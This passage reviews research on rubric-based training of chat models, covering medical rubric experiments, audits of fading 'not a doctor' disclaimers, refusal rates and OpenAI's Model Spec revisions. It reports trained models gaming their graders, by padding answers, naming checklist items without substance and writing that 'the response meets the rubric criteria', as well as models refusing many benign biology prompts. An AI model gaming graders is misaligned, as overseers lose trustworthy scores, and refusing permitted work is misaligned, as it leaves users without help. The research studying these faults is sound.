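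### The same criteria, combined differently

The study trained open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested their medical answers on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific checklists, which resemble the rubrics used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate physician criteria, held out from training, about whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user.

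Standard rubric training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model gave a 10,890-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was to avoid wordy or indirect referrals that could distract the user from seeking care.

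The researchers found signs of the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore lose its main advice, gain a medical term and score higher than before.

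They then trained further versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, changing one aspect of the method at a time.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the answer | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
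| Weighted sum, criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups plus the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and so did having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score. The weighted sum is therefore part of the cause, which comparing only the rubrics' texts would not reveal.

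Shortening the answers recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness. The shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000, so this result doesn't show that length is harmless. But length alone can't explain the damage, because the model trained on rewritten groups wrote even longer answers, at 9,800 characters, and scored nearly ten points higher on appropriateness.

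The table also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics lack important criteria. Adding one criterion, which required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped almost as much as grouping. The criterion had an advantage in this test because it required nearly what the appropriateness score measures and carried between a fifth and a half as much weight as all the other criteria combined. It also mainly penalized length. The training grader failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the figure to 82%, while deleting their key sentence raised it only to 57%.

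The two explanations are compatible, and using both remedies gave the best result, though appropriateness was still 11 points lower than before training. Changing only the weights did not help, although the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave formatting no weight.

The strength of training also contributes. These runs did not penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Adding a penalty at β = 0.01 barely helped. At β = 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3 and the answers shrank to 4,100 characters, but coverage reached only 28.4. The researchers conclude that the penalty worked by stopping the model from learning much.

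The measured fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8 points with a judge from the same family as the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts matched physicians' almost as well as physicians' verdicts matched one another's (0.62 against 0.65).

### Where rubric training helps

Medicine was the worst of the four subjects the researchers tried. They also had two judges compare answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

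| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna preferred it only narrowly in dialogue. Writing also improved by 16 points on a separate test of appropriateness, and the researchers don't know why.

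The difference between subjects may come partly from how the criteria are worded. In medicine, naming a checklist item without discussing it earned about a third as much credit as adding real substance. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a particular energy, naming an item earned no credit. A guideline that rewards an answer for mentioning something encourages hollow additions, which are less likely to satisfy a guideline that requires the work itself.

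Even so, science answers became longer and more repetitive, and the two judges disagreed about whether this mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers almost every time. When the researchers had it check those preferred answers for repetition and unhelpful material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. It detected padding when instructed to look for it but gave it little weight when choosing between whole answers, and human raters may do the same.

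### Repairing the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, suspected that models exploit a rubric because it never changes. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so one template can satisfy them everywhere. During standard medical training of an 8-billion-parameter model, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. This suggests that a general demand for good organization can lead to heavy formatting, even when no criterion requires headings.

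Their remedy removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on any one of them. (Anthropic had done something similar, drawing one principle at random for each comparison.) Removing 30 to 50% worked best. Late in training, the stronger judge's scores were up to 3 points higher on difficult HealthBench prompts and up to 7 points higher on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Peak scores hardly changed, so the method mostly slows the later decline. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

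*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, RubricArmor, which tests a rubric for weaknesses before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. If a judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats. In one example, an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia got full marks under the original rubric.

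Averaged over nine test sets, the revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, 3.12 points more than the best rival method. Models trained on them scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons, and their lead held when the researchers controlled for length and style. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

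Developers can also add penalties during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an AI reviewer checks high-scoring answers for tricks that the reward model wrongly rewards, then writes new criteria against them. Its instructions mention inflated length, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure. This addresses the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the checklist's author no longer has to foresee every fault.

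### Answers that claim to meet the criteria

A model can also learn to produce text telling the grader that it has done the work. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing models for rubric training. Some models imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric. Others wrote their own answers and learned to match the larger model's predictions for each next word. Both groups then received rubric training on science questions.

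After 600 steps, 75.2% of answers from the models that had imitated complete answers contained suspect phrases, such as references to the rubric or claims to be correct, compared with 1.7% for the other method. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, one model described the derivation without giving it, and wrote that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer from the other method that contained actual formulas.

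Wang and colleagues had the same grader check the suspect answers again, with a sentence in its instructions telling it not to give credit for such claims alone. The average score for the first method fell by about half, from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other method's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

The habit may have begun in the example answers, since the larger model that wrote them was told to maximize the rubric score. In another run without that instruction, the trained model wrote outlines that earned credit without the required content. Changing the examples changed how the model exploited the grader, but the grader still gave credit for promising content instead of providing it.

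### Guidelines written for people

None of these experiments tested human raters, so any lessons for their guidelines are inferences. The closest evidence comes from HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench rewards answers for including something and 22.5% penalizes faults. This is less lopsided than in the machine-written rubrics, but disclaimers and safety advice carry 18.6% of the weight, more than twice their share in RubricHub. People who write criteria, like models that do so, seem to find it easier to list what an answer should contain than what it should avoid.

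Raters who choose between two whole answers can decide that a missed emergency outweighs six useful reminders, much as the AI grader could when it gave one overall score. Under a guideline where raters score each quality separately and the developer adds the scores, the reminders are more likely to outweigh the missed emergency. If some failures should outweigh everything else, the guideline needs to list them.

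A checklist also needs to name the faults that matter, or raters may reward them, as Anthropic's raters did with evasive answers. Naming a fault may still not be enough, as ChatGPT's wordiness suggests.

Guideline authors could test their text as RubricArmor does, by writing a poor answer that follows every sentence of it. Just thinking about possible weaknesses may help much less. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues had a model describe faults without writing the bad answers, its rubrics picked the better answer 71.7% of the time, hardly more than the 70.1% for unrevised rubrics.

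Even a well-worded criterion depends on graders reading it carefully. In one HealthBench case that Wang and colleagues print, a user with a sore neck from looking at a phone is fairly sure it isn't an emergency. A physician's criterion takes off 5 points unless the answer recommends professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse or numbness develops. This advice is useful because it tells the user when to worry. But a grader that gives full credit for meeting part of a criterion, as graders did in over a third of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, might accept "consult a doctor" instead. A human rater in a hurry could make the same mistake. The model would then learn to give the stock disclaimer instead of the specific advice in the criterion.

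## How often deployed assistants hedge, disclaim and over-format

Released assistants are far less likely than they were a few years ago to say that they are not doctors, but they still refer nearly everyone to a doctor. Measurements of released models can show when such a change happened and how developers compare, but not whether a developer rewrote its rating guidelines, changed its training method, edited a system prompt or wanted a product that sounded more confident.

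### The vanishing "I am not a doctor"

The main evidence of a decline comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025). They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They asked 17 language models from five developers each question three times. An answer counted as containing a disclaimer only if it explicitly disclaimed medical expertise, for example by stating that the model was an AI or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a physician did not count. They queried all the models in early 2025, so the years in the table are release dates.

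| Release year | Average share with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, six others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The decline was less smooth than it looks from the averages. The starting point of 26.3% comes from one model, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on medication safety. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the average. The other eight models averaged about 1.3%, so most developers had nearly dropped the disclaimer by then, and Google followed a model generation later.

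The researchers also submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26 to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

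### Referrals have not vanished

Cautionary language is much more common in medical answers when referrals to a professional are counted along with disclaimers. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025 and counted both. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms got worse, and fewer than 1% contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in the study by Sharma and colleagues, told the user outright to see a professional in 89% of its answers here. *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B* (2024) reports a similar gap for the earlier ChatGPT-3.5, which recommended a doctor in 61.4% of answers but said it was not one in only 10.8%.

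The largest follow-up, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. It presented each of 19 cases in three ways, as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one and a person describing themselves. An AI judge found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers and a "not a doctor" disclaimer in 11%. The 85% figure is uncertain, because human coders found such advice in only 74% of a validation sample and often disagreed with one another about it.

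The table compares an older and a newer model from six developers, using only the answers to people who described themselves.

| Older and newer model | "Not a doctor" | Advises a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12%, 0% | 94%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31%, 1% | 98%, 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | 2%, 3% | 95%, 94% |
| Grok 4.3, Grok 4.6 | 56%, 40% | 98%, 100% |
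| Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 91%, 51% | 99%, 100% |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | 27%, 1% | 99%, 95% |

The disclaimer became rarer in five of these six pairs, while referrals changed little. But Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across all 41 models, and other pairs would give different results. For example, two older Qwen models included disclaimers in only 8% and 2% of these answers, so Alibaba's rate rose steeply before it fell.

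A disclaimer is also only one sign of caution. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions, yet none of the nine Claude models in the audit gave the disclaimer in more than 5% of answers to patients. They recommended seeing a professional in 86 to 99% of those answers, which may be what Anthropic meant. Specific warnings are another sign. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), three models listed reasons not to exercise in all 360 of their plans and added warnings to at least 94%.

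The most consequential form of caution may be leaving information out, which a count of stock phrases would miss. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When Flathers and colleagues asked the model simply what it would recommend, it mentioned the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. Only the clinicians' version of the question named the diagnosis, so the asker's role may not explain the whole difference.

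### Why the dates don't identify a cause

Some changes happened too fast for a new generation of models to explain them. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers on mammograms in 11.7% of answers from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 1.7% from the August version and none from the November version. OpenAI evidently changed something between updates to the same model. The cause could have been new rating guidelines, new example answers, a different reward or stronger training on an existing reward. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) found that refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by date and by chatbot more than by complaint. This suggests that developers' updates affected the refusals, but it doesn't show what the updates contained.

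Developers may also have had commercial reasons to drop disclaimers. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, who suggests that companies competing for users may do so to win trust. Sharma and colleagues found that models with fewer disclaimers tended to interpret images more accurately, so developers may have thought the warning less necessary. Both explanations fit the dates, and either might well have led a company to rewrite its guidelines.

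How often an assistant gives disclaimers can depend more on the prompt than on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of its mental-health answers to Sharma and colleagues' search-style questions, but in 12% of its answers to the patient case descriptions from Flathers and colleagues. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025) reports that GPT-4o included cautionary statements in 1.3% of its answers about Kawasaki disease with one style of prompt and in around 70% with another. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* (2026) reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Figures from different studies therefore can't be treated as a single trend.

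The two large audits also used the developers' APIs, which leave out consumer apps' system prompts. These prompts can change behavior noticeably. For example, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. A company can also put the warning on the page around the answer, as Google does with the AI summaries above its search results. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory criticized the company for giving that warning too little prominence.

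### Do users need the warning?

Sharma and colleagues regard the loss of disclaimers as dangerous because people may mistake a fluent answer for expert guidance and delay treatment or treat themselves wrongly. Even a model that is usually right, they argue, can mislead someone who trusts it completely. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. In their results across all models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers on symptoms and treatment but only 4.8% of answers on emergencies and 2.5% on medication safety, where an error can do severe harm. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), two later models, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, added a health disclaimer to every text answer about back pain but to none of their answers about images.

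The case against stock warnings is that they give the reader little information. Informative warnings would appear more often where the advice was worse, but *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) found almost no such relationship for DeepSeek R1. A warning can also make bad advice look responsible. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), some models responded to risky questions about eating disorders by recommending a specialist, then gave dietary advice that was often unsafe.

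Evidence on how people react to disclaimers is thin. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about common complaints. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50 to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from about 41 to 88% for those without. The answers also differed in accuracy, tone and subject, so these ranges don't isolate the disclaimer's effect. One answer contained the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, followed by a disclaimer. Most participants would have sought a second opinion, but most had also recognized that the advice was wrong. Reis and colleagues cite one earlier study in which disclaimers had little effect and another in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a professional.

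Both sides want warnings specific to the case, and Denecke and Gabarron recommend naming the symptom and what to do about it. The decline in disclaimers probably removed some clutter, since most answers still included a referral. It may have harmed users whose answers had neither a disclaimer nor a referral, but none of these studies followed users.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Current models seldom refuse the harmless questions in older tests, but some still refuse many in newer or more specialized ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that six models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest but 15.2 to 45.2% in a newer set called FalseReject. About half of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from a separate classifier.

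Refusal rates on biology prompts vary widely between developers. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 benign research prompts, each tried five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of these attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. On the full set, which also contains riskier prompts, models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1%. This gap depends on how the prompts are framed, since one alternative version raised the Amazon model's refusal rate to 86.7%.

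A single over-refusal rate can mislead. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 rarely refused benign prompts on Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. That same month, the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluator Vals AI.

A classifier is a separate program that screens the conversation, so when it blocks a request, the rating guidelines for answers are not the cause, and retraining the assistant to be less cautious would not remove the block. Anthropic acknowledged in September that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 would still block some benign uses, because the model's greater hacking skills required a wider safety margin. It also reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

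### Tone, length and formatting

People have complained about chatbots' stock phrases since ChatGPT came out. In 2023, the AI company Arthur measured how closely chatbots' answers to 1,000 general questions resembled the sentence "as an AI language model, I don’t have personal opinions, emotions, or beliefs". More of GPT-4's answers resembled it than GPT-3.5's, and none of Cohere's did. Arthur called its threshold for resemblance "somewhat arbitrary". The disclaimer was also a fair reply to some of the questions, as it is when someone asks a chatbot why it loves a person.

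OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published in March, promises fewer needless refusals and caveats, and fewer moralizing preambles. OpenAI attributes the changes to feedback from users, who had described the previous model as overly cautious or preachy. In one example, a user wants help with the trajectory of a long-distance archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant opens with what it can't help with, while GPT-5.3 Instant responds with questions about the arrow's weight and the bow's strength. OpenAI gives percentages for the reduction in false statements but none for caveats, preambles or refusals, so readers can't tell how common these were or how far they declined.

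In May, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant would be less wordy, use less formatting and ask fewer unnecessary questions. The figures Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) again concern accuracy. Just over three weeks later, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced an update with fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses", which suggests the first attempt had not gone far enough.

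Independent measurements of length mostly compare models at a single point in time. In the study by Reis and colleagues, answers to the same patients averaged 215 words from Claude Sonnet 4, 267 from GPT-4o, 353 from DeepSeek V3 and 785 from Grok 3. Longer answers did not contain stronger referrals, so safety advice can't explain the difference. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 gave shorter, often bulleted advice on fasting with kidney disease, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote longer prose. A developer could reasonably choose either style, since bullets may suit patients who find health information hard to follow and prose may suit those who want the background.

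OpenAI's own examples show why announcements about a model's style should include measurements. To illustrate the more direct style of GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI published an old and a new answer to a user who couldn't find love in San Francisco. The old answer opens with "you're not broken", which OpenAI calls unhelpful, and has six numbered sections. The new answer drops that line but reassures the user in other words, and it is about 40% longer, with nine numbered sections.

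## How guideline authors have rewritten their texts

When developers rewrite their guidelines, they show which behavior they have come to regard as a fault. Most developers keep their rating guidelines private, so outsiders can rarely see these changes. But outsiders can compare successive behavior documents, which publicly state how a developer's models should act. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since May 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its early lists of principles for Claude with a long constitution that gives reasons.

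### Public documents and private instructions

OpenAI intended the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024) as guidelines for researchers and data labelers creating training data from human feedback. The company had not yet used the document in that form, but it had based parts of it on instructions from earlier training, so some of the public wording probably resembles what raters had already been reading.

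The connection has since become harder to trace. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it writes the Spec mainly for people, not for the model. Much of the work is summarizing internal decisions on behavior and safety, and the public text omits some finer distinctions. It usually describes behavior that OpenAI expects to achieve within about three months.

A new sentence in the Model Spec may therefore come before or after a change in raters' instructions, or have no counterpart there. It is good evidence of what OpenAI considered a fault, but weaker evidence of what raters were told, and it doesn't show whether models changed as a result. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of scenarios that OpenAI uses to test whether models follow the Spec. The company reports that newer models comply better overall, although a small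 part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer policies. These overall results can't show what any single sentence contributed.

### OpenAI's first rewrite

OpenAI (2025) published a much longer version in February 2025, nine months after the first. OpenAI reports that some of the changes drew on pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the models' behavior and proposed rules. The table compares the two versions.

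| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Encourages phrases such as "I think" and "It might be" | Express doubt when it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" |
| Caveats in general | No general warning | "avoid excessive hedging", disclaimers, repeated apologies and reminders of being an AI |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | "Any disclaimer or disclosure should be concise" | "A concise disclaimer should also be included" |
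| Refusals | One sentence, never preachy | Typically one sentence, never preachy, no "meta commentary on the assistant" |
| Reply to a user who insists the Earth is flat | "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs" | "Scientific consensus says otherwise" |
| Length | A list of reasons for longer answers and a list for shorter ones | The same two lists |

The change in the first row matters most for reflexive hedging. Raters can easily check for phrases on an approved list, and a model can use those phrases whether or not it has any reason for doubt. In 2025, OpenAI kept the phrases as examples but added a test of whether the uncertainty would affect what the user does. Someone measuring out medicine may well act differently after learning that the dose is uncertain, while someone who asks about a cannonball and a pumpkin will do nothing differently after learning that the pumpkin's material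 matters.

Both versions rank the possible outcomes in the same order, with a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a needless hedge on a right answer costs *a*, and a hedge on a wrong answer saves *b*. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, hedging is worthwhile when

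(1 − p) × b > p × a

or when p is below b/(a + b). If the cost and the saving are equal, the assistant should hedge when it is less than 50% sure. If the saving is nine times the cost, it should hedge whenever it is less than 90% sure. Raters have to supply these values themselves, and a rater who thinks hedges cost nothing will always favor them. The new warning against excessive hedging tells raters that hedges do have a cost. OpenAI's explanation is that such comments make the interaction less efficient and that users may find them condescending.

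The warning's examples include "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" and "as a large language model". OpenAI had complained about a version of the second phrase when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. The 2024 text already marked some replies with such reminders as bad, but it gave no general rule, so readers had to infer one from those replies.

Another addition addresses a fault even closer to the one in InstructGPT's pumpkin answer. OpenAI now wanted a straightforward answer, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", when a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. Its example was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The assistant should reply "Yes, of course they should!" rather than call this a complex question with many perspectives. The 2024 version had concentrated on describing the significant views on topics that have several, and a model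 trained on it could learn that balance is good in general, as it could from ratings of answers about abortion and religion.

OpenAI made the same correction to its example reply about a flat Earth. In the 2024 version, the assistant politely avoided the facts once the user had rejected them. In the 2025 version, it still declined to argue, but it first stated what scientists have concluded.

### A stronger call for disclaimers

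On medical, legal and financial questions, however, OpenAI moved toward asking for disclaimers. In 2024, it wanted any disclaimer to be concise, explain what the assistant couldn't provide, and recommend a professional as appropriate. In 2025, it wrote that a disclaimer "should also be included". The disclaimer could state that the assistant was not a professional, recommend a qualified one when appropriate, or do both.

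OpenAI changed one of its examples to match. When a user asks whether to buy shares in a company, the assistant in the 2024 example declines to give direct financial advice, points out that most people do better with index funds, and offers to help weigh the decision. In the 2025 version, the assistant adds that it "might be a good idea to speak with a licensed financial professional". If raters copy the examples in their guidelines, as the workers in the study by Parmar and colleagues did, the added sentence could have more influence than the rule it illustrates.

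The rule on regulated advice also outranks the warning against excessive hedging. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority. A company that builds a product on the model can override the rule on regulated advice, but an ordinary user can't. The warning against hedging has the lowest level, so context alone can override it. On a medical question, the model should therefore include the disclaimer.

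The most familiar disclaimer, "I am not a doctor", was disappearing from the answers of OpenAI's models just as the public text began to call for disclaimers more firmly. The models could still have met the new standard with a referral, because the wording allowed either a disclaimer or a referral. But the revision can't explain the decline, which had begun earlier and was the opposite of what the new wording encouraged.

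The best medical example in both versions contains no stock phrase. A user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up quickly. The answer names the likely cause, explains it, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, or if the user has a condition that could explain it. As with the sore neck, a rater looking only for a disclaimer would accept "consult a doctor" as readily as this specific advice.

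### From lectures to curt refusals

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant to keep refusals to a sentence and never preach. In one example, a user asks for racist jokes. The bad answer says the assistant can't in good conscience condone racism and suggests celebrating diversity instead. The good answer is "Sorry, I can't help with that."

In 2025, OpenAI specified the form of a refusal more closely, as a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't help. Even "unfortunately I can't" now counted as unwanted commentary. This template prevents lectures, but users don't learn why they were refused or what help is still available.

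OpenAI already allowed exceptions. If a user writes "I want to shoot someone", OpenAI treats a bare refusal as a minor fault and prefers an answer that suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. The 2024 example answer to a question about suicide methods broke off after an apology and the start of a suggestion. The 2025 version is three paragraphs long. It gives the US crisis number and tells people elsewhere to check with local health services, which avoids directing them to a hotline for the wrong country.

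In September 2025, OpenAI replaced its general refusal style with "safe completion", in which the model helps as much as it safely can. OpenAI expected this to make answers near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. The sequence of changes suggests that OpenAI used a short template to stop preachy refusals and later found the template too unhelpful, though changes in training may also have made the longer style safer to use.

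OpenAI also began to treat moralizing as a fault in ordinary answers. In one example from February 2025, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The bad answer gives only the ethical case for adoption, and the company notes that its tone could alienate people with valid reasons to choose a breeder. In an example from the company's March 2026 explanation, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides a plan, while the bad one first asks the user to address the ethics of starting the business.

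OpenAI's model answers still include moral caveats, but some are now shorter. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the 2024 answer has 66 words on his crimes and the complexity of historical figures before its first point. The 2025 answer has 45 and introduces the argument before the caveat.

### Length, lists and offers of more help

OpenAI's guidance on length changed more slowly. In both early versions, OpenAI asked for "thorough and detailed responses" and warned against redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money, but didn't explain how to weigh one against the other. A rater could defend almost any length by citing one instruction or the other, so raters who preferred longer answers could favor them without breaking a rule.

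The 2025 text added that the assistant should not repeat substantial parts of the user's request. InstructGPT had done this when it repeated a user's definition of "serendipity" before writing the requested sentence. OpenAI also added an example about the capital of France, in which the right answer is a single sentence and the wrong one begins with the country's location, history and cuisine.

By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tied length to the kind of question, with longer answers for complicated topics, step-by-step advice and sensitive matters, and shorter ones for casual conversation and simple factual questions. This instruction is more useful to a rater, who can judge whether an answer's length suits the question.

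The 2024 document may also be a written source of heavy formatting, which none of the developers' reports on their own models explained. It told the assistant to default to "markdown formatting and a chatty style with clarifying questions" in conversations with people. (Markdown is a simple code for headings, bold type and lists.) The February 2025 version kept Markdown as the standard format but told the assistant to use formatting "judiciously". The original default is a weak explanation for bulleted lists, since Markdown doesn't require them and Chatbot Arena's voters favor formatted answers anyway. The correction was also not enough by itself, since OpenAI was still updating ChatGPT to produce fewer long, bullet-heavy answers in May 2026, 15 months later.

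ChatGPT's habit of ending answers with an offer may have a similar history. Both early versions encouraged follow-up questions, including whether the user would like more detail. In 2025, OpenAI added "If you'd like" to the offer to look up analyst reports in the example about shares. By October of that year, it wanted relevant, specific questions, asked "not merely to keep the conversation going". In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", and its first example of such phrasing was "If you want…". The order of events fits a habit that began with an instruction and then grew too strong, but the habit may instead have come from raters who liked the offers. OpenAI has not reported which it was.

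### Why OpenAI keeps explicit rules

In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI argues against replacing detailed rules with "be helpful and safe" and leaving the rest to an intelligent model. It says intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but can't determine which values should take priority when they conflict. People who disagree about the right behavior also need a text that they can criticize and change. With a published rule, users can tell whether an unwelcome behavior is a mistake or what the company intended.

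OpenAI also wants rules specific enough that two readers would usually agree on whether an answer complies. Developers need something similar from rating guidelines. Explicit rules let different departments discuss the same behavior, provide a list of things to test, and help when a model lacks information about the user's circumstances. The company compares its approach to a legal system, which has a constitution but also needs rulings on particular cases.

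Some rules exist only because earlier models were less capable. In its February 2025 text, OpenAI told models without hidden reasoning to work through hard problems in the answer itself, even if the result looked more like an inner monologue than a polished solution. This made answers longer, but a model that gave its answer first was more likely to make a mistake. Newer models have learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. In August 2026, in the newest revision it lists, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for older models. A rater who kept applying the old instruction would have rewarded text that no longer helped.

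The August revision also clarified how to handle questions with false or unsupported premises, a problem that OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT had addressed with the Hillary Clinton question. It added a section instructing the assistant to be clear about its capabilities and limits. Like the rule on disclaimers, this could improve an answer if raters reward information about a relevant limit, or add another stock sentence if they reward any mention of one.

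OpenAI acknowledges that explicit rules won't cover everything that matters. It lists communicating uncertainty well among the broader skills it expects future systems to need. Hedging may therefore be one of the habits that a rule alone is least likely to handle.

### Anthropic's turn to reasons

Anthropic began with short principles for an AI grader, and in 2022 it reworded some of them to discourage harsh answers. The list it published for Claude in 2023 had much the same form. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer but avoid answers that were too preachy or over-reactive, and Anthropic left the grader to judge how much preaching was too much.

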